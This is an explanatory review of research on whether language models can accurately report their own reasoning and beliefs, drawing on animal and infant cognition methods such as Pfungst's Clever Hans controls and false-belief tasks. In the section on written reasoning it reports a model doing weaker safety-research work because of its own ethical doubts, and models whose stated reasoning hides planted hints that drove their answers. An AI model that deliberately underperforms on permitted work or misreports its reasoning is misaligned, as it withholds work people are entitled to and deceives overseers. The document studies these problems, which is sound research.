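Ordinary training may seldom correct models' self-descriptions, but researchers can try to correct them. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dillon Plunkett and others trained models to give features randomly chosen weights when making decisions. For example, a model might learn to give natural light three times as much weight as floor area when choosing a flat. The models could accurately report these weights when asked. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have taken them from what people usually say about flats. But they might have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing the decision as it happened.

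*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that a model needs much less data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model, which suggests that the model already has some useful information. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training models to report simple signals in their own activations. The parts of the model that detected injected anomalies also helped to report these naturally occurring signals. The study leaves open whether models have privileged access before this training. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that such access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but isn't general or reliable.

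Training may create a new ability instead of revealing an old one, but this matters little to an interpreter who only wants accurate reports. A more serious problem is that the researchers already knew the correct answers, since they had chosen the weights or measured the signals. Nobody has a list of a model's actual beliefs to train its reports against, so researchers would have to hope that accuracy about the weights carried over to beliefs. Binder and colleagues found that training on self-prediction didn't consistently improve performance on other kinds of self-knowledge.

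### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning becomes part of the context, so the model can use it to produce the answer. For example, a model that writes "carry the 1" halfway through a sum may use those words when it adds the next digits. Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 came after its answer, so it couldn't have affected the answer.

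Dalton tested this by preventing a model from attending to one step of its written reasoning and measuring how much its later predictions changed. The measure compares the probability of each possible token with the step visible (*P*) and hidden (*Q*):

change = sum over all tokens of *P* × log(*P*/*Q*)

Suppose the next digit is 9 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1 when the step is visible, and each has probability 0.5 when the step is hidden. The change is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if hiding the step made no difference to the probabilities.

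Olmo's developers have released versions of the model from successive stages of post-training. Reasoning steps that used a carry mattered more in the later versions than in the earliest, while steps that only repeated the problem mattered little in any of them. The final version, which had been rewarded for correct answers, was 6.2 percentage points more accurate at addition when it reasoned in writing. The earlier versions also did better when Dalton gave them its reasoning. So "I carried the 1" can be a true account of a sum the model did in writing, even though it can be false when the model did the sum silently.

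Written reasoning can also reveal attitudes. OpenAI could link GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research to ethical doubts because those doubts appeared in its written reasoning.

A model's stated reasoning often omits what caused its answer. To test this, researchers ask the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C only when the hint is there, the hint caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models used planted hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of cases. It also describes an experiment in which the correct option always came first in the worked examples, and models then tended to choose the first option.

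*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites figures from several studies. In a 2025 study, reasoning models that used a hint disclosed it in only 1 to 20% of cases. In a 2026 comparison of 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, the faithfulness of their reasoning ranged from 39.7 to 89.9%, and training method predicted it better than size did. Another study found that rewarding models only for correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without making the answers less accurate.

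That last result is compatible with Dalton's finding that the same kind of reward went with written carries that mattered more, because the studies measure different things. A written step can contribute to an answer even if the text leaves out another cause, and the addition problems contained no hint to leave out. The steps can also come after the answer, as in a maths example from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, where Claude first settled on the number the calculation should reach and then found steps that led there.

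These omissions affect which beliefs an interpreter can attribute. Suppose an agent writes that a bridge will hold because inspectors approved it. A reader would expect the agent to change its conclusion on learning that the inspectors had found cracks. But if the agent was instead following the user's remark that the bridge looked fine, it might not change its conclusion.

What a model writes is usually better evidence than what it leaves out. If an agent writes that a file may be out of date and then checks the date, an interpreter has good reason to think it doubted the file. But a model may follow the user's opinion even if its reasoning never mentions that opinion. A researcher can test for this by deleting the opinion and running the task again.

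## Tests of belief designed for animals, infants and adults

Psychologists have long tested animals and infants by removing a suspected cue and running the task again. These subjects can't explain their own behaviour and lack part of the background that human adults share.

Apes share most of our evolutionary history, so a researcher can assume that a chimpanzee gets hungry, sees much as she does and looks towards whatever interests it. This makes its behaviour fairly easy to interpret, but it doesn't share our language, so she can't explain a task to it or ask what it thinks. A language model can follow her instructions and answer at length, but because it didn't evolve as we did, she can't assume that it wants anything, and she can't watch where it looks. Its answers are hard to interpret because they may only resemble what a person would say. An infant has a human body and human needs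 but can't yet talk or do much with its hands.

### How Pfungst exposed Clever Hans

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans was famous for adding numbers, reading clocks and recognising pieces of music. He answered by tapping a hoof. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells his story as a lesson for AI research. Observers first suspected the trainer of signalling the answers, but Hans could perform when the trainer was away, and an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine.

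In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing this by comparing trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. To test addition, for example, Pfungst and the horse's owner, Mr von Osten, each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so only Hans could know the sum. In other trials, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders that hid the questioner from view.

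| Test | Correct with the help | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers (help: questioner knows the answer) | 98% | 8% |
| Adding two whispered numbers (help: questioner knows the answer) | 94% | 10% |
| Tapping a requested number (help: Hans can see the questioner) | 89% | 6% |

Pfungst noticed the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Other questioners made the same movements without knowing it.

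A slightly worse experiment would have led to the wrong conclusion. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. He counted these trials separately, and Hans got 72% of them right, compared with 24% of the trials in which he certainly saw nobody. If Pfungst had combined the two groups, as von Osten did, Hans would have seemed to score about 53% without seeing anyone.

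Controls of this kind can also support claims about an animal's abilities. Rico, a border collie, seemed to know the names of more than 200 objects. Researchers tested him by putting the objects in one room while his owner waited in another and couldn't signal to him. Rico fetched the right object 37 times out of 40.

The wording of a question could give a language model a cue, as von Osten's head movement did for his horse, if the person who wrote the question knew the answer. The cue could also be in the training text, where a researcher would have more trouble finding it.

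### The false-belief task

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced a test of whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In one version, a boy called Maxi leaves some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out, and somebody moves the chocolate to a green one. The researcher asks where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. Children usually begin to choose the blue cupboard at about the age of four. Younger children tend to choose the green one, where the chocolate is.

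The test works only if Maxi's belief is false. If he had watched the move, a child could give the right answer by saying where the chocolate was. To answer "blue", she has to distinguish what Maxi believes from what she believes.

The task therefore tests whether a subject can represent somebody else's belief, not what the subject itself believes. The researcher assumes the child thinks the chocolate is in the green cupboard, but bases that assumption on the child having seen or heard about the move, not on her answer about Maxi. If a model answers "blue", that is some evidence that it can work out what Maxi believes, but it doesn't establish that the model has any beliefs about chocolate, or about Burundi.

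Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, gave a written version to GPT-3 and to people. They wrote 12 new stories, each in 16 versions. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket, either while he watches or while he is out. The last sentence is unfinished, for example "Sean thinks the book is in the". To score GPT-3, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the two endings:

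log-odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

If a model gives "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, the log-odds of "box" over "basket" are log 3, or about 1.1. A positive number means the model favors "box", which is correct if Sean was out of the room during the move and wrong if he saw it. GPT-3 was right 74.5% of the time, and people were right 82.7% of the time.

The human figure depends on which participants the researchers counted. They excluded nearly half of the 1,156 participants, mostly for failing to say correctly where the object was at the start and end of the story. Without those checks, people who named one of the two places were right 73.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-3. Trott and colleagues reasonably think that attentive readers are a better comparison, but the gap between people and GPT-3 was small for a model from 2022.

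They also describe three ways to interpret GPT-3's success. If we accept this evidence from infants and apes, perhaps we should accept it from a model too. Someone who is certain that a model can't reason about beliefs will conclude that the test is faulty. Or the test may work for people but not for models, because a model can pass it without reasoning about beliefs. A similar dispute about apes suggests how to make progress. An ape might treat another animal as ignorant when that animal's eyes are closed, when its head is turned or when a barrier blocks its view. An ape that responds the same way in all three situations probably groups them as cases of not seeing, because they have little else in common. Similarly varied tests could provide evidence that a model reasons about beliefs.

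### Newer models and altered stories

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test with 41 models whose weights are public. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move, and the best again scored 74.5%. The models were fairly small, and larger ones generally did better.

People and models both expected a mistake more often when the last sentence began "Sean thinks the book is in the" than when it began "Sean goes to get the book from the". The effect was about as strong in people as in a typical model, so the tendency to treat "thinks" as a sign of doubt could be learned from text alone. But people responded more strongly than any of these models to what Sean had seen.

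The leading commercial models now pass the standard test easily, so researchers have changed the stories to see whether the models still pass. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early example by the psychologist Tomer Ullman. A character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If the bag is opaque, she will think it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if she believed the label.

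Newer models may have trained on Ullman's stories, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new ones. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and a version of Claude solved most of them but did badly on two. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and goes to school, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In the other, Lin moves the flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. Adu should see where the flower is as soon as he comes in. The models scored zero on both stories, except that GPT-5 got half marks on the aquarium one. In its reasoning, Claude called the suitcase story "a classic false belief task".

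Some people might do no better. Readers are told that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and one question is only where he thinks the flower is. A reader who imagines him in the doorway, before he looks round, could reasonably answer "the bag". De Haan and colleagues compared only models on these stories, so they can't rule out that some people would answer this way.

Other evidence also suggests that models sometimes attribute false beliefs where there are none. On one test that de Haan and colleagues discuss, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36% of the true-belief questions. A system that always named the object's old location would score 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second. The older GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.5% on false-belief questions and 80.5% on true-belief ones. o1-preview apparently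 did better on false-belief questions partly because it treated many true-belief questions as if they were false-belief ones too. However, o1-preview is now well out of date.

Games can test models without the familiar stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z, against programs that reasoned about their opponent to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted to each program and did better than people. The model's expectation about its opponent guides its choice of move, so the experiment also gives some evidence about what the model itself expects, if it is trying to win.

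The same researchers' other game shows the risk of relying on scores. In each round, a worker chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. When the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash predict the employer's choice before each move, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4. But its predictions were less accurate than chance, so it can't have earned more by forming accurate beliefs about the employer.

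*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could give others true or false beliefs through planning and action, not just conversation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to act, its odds of creating a false belief were about a sixth of its odds of creating a true one. People also found false beliefs harder to create.

### How models track a character's belief

Researchers can also look at how a model solves these stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes probes of small models' activations that could separately read what a character believes and what is true in the story.

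*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the process in more detail, mainly in Llama 3 70B. In a story like those in the paper, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the researchers ask what Carla believes hers contains. The activations at the end of the question first represent something like "the second drink". Later layers use this to look back at the story and retrieve the word "coffee".

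To check this, the researchers ran a second story in which Carla came first and her drink was tea, and copied activations from it into the first run. Copying activations from after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea". Copying them from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This would happen if those layers held "the first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story. This result is strong evidence that the model follows a procedure, at least in simple stories that it gets right.

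Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used even shorter texts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that models store a colour in one place and that a separate mechanism, active when the question is asked, selects either Anna's view or reality. Changing the stored colour altered answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna, so the stored colour isn't marked as a belief. *Mechanist* (2026) reports that components that separate beliefs from facts form gradually during pretraining, so post-training isn't needed to create them.

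None of these mechanisms stores the model's own beliefs. In the cup experiment, "reality" is only what the text states, so a model can answer "red" without believing anything about a real cup. Steele and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether what they found meets Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed standards for belief.

### Failing a test and lacking an ability

A student who knows the subject may fail an exam because she is anxious, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. Psychologists therefore distinguish performance, how well a subject does on a test, from competence, what it could do under ideal conditions. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue that AI researchers are quick to suspect a model of cheating when it passes a test but seldom ask whether something other than a lack of competence made it fail.

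Anthropocentric bias means judging models by human standards without a good reason, and it can lead to two errors. One is to conclude from a failure that a model lacks an ability, while ignoring auxiliary factors, which are other things that can cause the failure. The other is to dismiss a successful strategy because people don't use it.

Their first example of an auxiliary factor concerns the two ways of testing grammar that Song and colleagues compared. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that asking a model to choose between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" gave different and often worse results than comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. Answering the question requires the model to judge sentences, which is a separate skill from following the rules of grammar.

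Another example concerns sentences with clauses inside clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", where a reader has to match "are" to "keys". Yair Lakretz and others found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than models did. But the people got instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

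Models can also fail because they have too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the same model may fail a problem when it can write only a little reasoning and solve it when it can write more. One process may also interfere with another, as when small networks trained on a kind of arithmetic learn a general method but still make mistakes because of memorised answers.

A determined defender could explain away any failure like this. Millière and Rathkopf offer some protection by requiring that an auxiliary factor actually lowers performance and is separate from the ability being tested. The second condition can be hard to apply, as a dispute about letter puzzles shows. If "abc" changes to "abd", most people will change "pqrs" to "pqrt". Mitchell and Martha Lewis set similar puzzles with the alphabet in a different order. People did well, but GPT models did much worse, which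 Mitchell takes as a sign that the models' reasoning by analogy is fragile. Taylor Webb and others replied that these puzzles require counting along the new alphabet, which models do badly without software to help. Giving the models that software is a fair way to settle the matter, because if their scores recover, the difficulty was with counting.

De Haan and colleagues suspect that models fail the flower stories because they can't picture the room. A researcher could test this in the same way, by asking the model whether Adu can see the flower from the door. If the model answered that he can but still said he thinks the flower is in the bag, its problem would be with reasoning about belief.

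The grammar example is harder to apply to belief. The probability of a sentence is a sensible measure of grammar because ungrammatical sentences are rare in text, but false sentences are common, so probability is a weaker measure of belief. Also, a model can know grammar without being able to judge sentences, whereas acting on a claim may be part of believing it. A model that outputs the right answer but never uses it may therefore lack the belief itself, not just the ability to show it.

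Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the second error with addition. A model that memorised thousands of sums can't add, but one with a general method can, even if no person uses that method. So Claude's use of two parallel routes to reach 95, instead of the school method, doesn't in itself count against it, though failure on longer numbers would. On this view, human abilities are a reasonable starting point for research but not a requirement. Representationalists can largely agree, since they don't require an internal state to look like a human one. They would still deny belief to a system that passed every test from a list of memorised answers, and that wouldn't be prejudice.

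### Principles for testing unfamiliar minds

Mitchell draws six principles from research on animals and young children:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in the subject.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and use controls to test the alternatives.
3. Vary the test to see whether the success holds up.
4. Find out how the subject produces its answers.
5. Separate performance from competence.
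6. Study the failures, and take negative results seriously.

Mitchell illustrates the second principle with a long dispute about infants. In 2007, researchers showed babies a puppet struggling up a hill. A second puppet helped it up, and a third pushed it down. Most babies then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kind behaviour. In 2012, another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top after being helped. When this team made the climber bounce after being pushed down instead, the babies' preference changed. The first team replied that the new puppets had made the climber's goal harder to recognise. A 2024 study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

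Infants can also know more than their behaviour shows. Infants under about nine months don't search for a hidden toy, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't realise it still exists. Many psychologists now think that infants understand this earlier but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements.

Accuracy alone isn't enough, as Mitchell's group found when it gave models puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a rule. When they produced the right grid, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and models about 70%. Some models had found patterns in the numbers that stood for the colours in their version of the puzzle.

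Sorting errors by type can also show what to fix, which a single score does not. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) examined 40 wrong answers from a system that turns each story into a formal record of events before answering. In 13 cases, the record was wrong. In the other 27, the system recorded the events correctly but made mistakes about beliefs or about what would have happened if events had been different.

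### What carries over to models

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) argues for a science that borrows methods from animal research and takes account of each system's limits. Mitchell's principles carry over easily, since controls and varied tests don't depend on what the subject wants or where it came from, but many of the experiments do. A researcher can interpret an ape's search for hidden food because she knows apes have drives such as hunger, and she can interpret a baby's reach for a puppet because she knows people reach for things they like.

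*CheeseBench* (2026) gives language models tasks based on published rodent experiments, with a numerical reward as the only feedback. Food motivates a hungry rat, but a numerical reward, like a bet, may not motivate a model. A low score could therefore mean that the model failed to learn or that it never tried to increase the reward.

If a chimpanzee and a person behave alike in the same situation, their common ancestry also gives some reason to suspect that similar processes produce the behaviour. Language models lack that ancestry, but researchers can examine their processing directly, as Prakash and colleagues did. This replaces an assumption with evidence, though only for the models and stories studied. Human-like concepts in a model are weaker evidence of similar processing, since a model can have the concept of a cupboard without handling Maxi's beliefs as a person would.

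Models have practical advantages as subjects. Pfungst had to work around bad weather, crowds and von Osten's interruptions, and the horse became less accurate towards evening. Trott's group gave each person only one story, so that earlier stories couldn't influence later answers. GPT-3 could take all 192 versions, each in a separate context. But OpenAI has since withdrawn the version of GPT-3 that Trott's group tested, so nobody can repeat the original experiment.

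A more serious drawback is that a model, unlike Hans, may have read about the test, because language models train on psychology papers and on criticisms of earlier models. In a study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 predicted how people would respond to a false-belief story with four containers. Between 46% and 62% of its written reasoning mentioned published findings, mostly from simpler experiments with two containers. It predicted that people would give the original container a probability of 80 to 85%, but the real figures were 59 to 71%. Recalling research was a sensible way to make this prediction, but the same knowledge could help a model pass the test itself. Writing new stories is only a partial solution, as Claude's "classic" suitcase problem showed.

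Researchers could get closer to a model's own beliefs by putting it in Maxi's position. Suppose a coding agent saves a report in one folder and starts another job, and a researcher then moves the file. She makes two copies of the agent and tells only one about the move. If the uninformed copy goes to the old folder and the informed copy to the new one, the difference comes from what each was told. She would need to repeat the test with other files and less direct hints, in case the informed copy was just following the last folder name it had received. The test doesn't depend on motives such as an ape's hunger or a child's curiosity, because the agent's task gives it a reason to look for the file.
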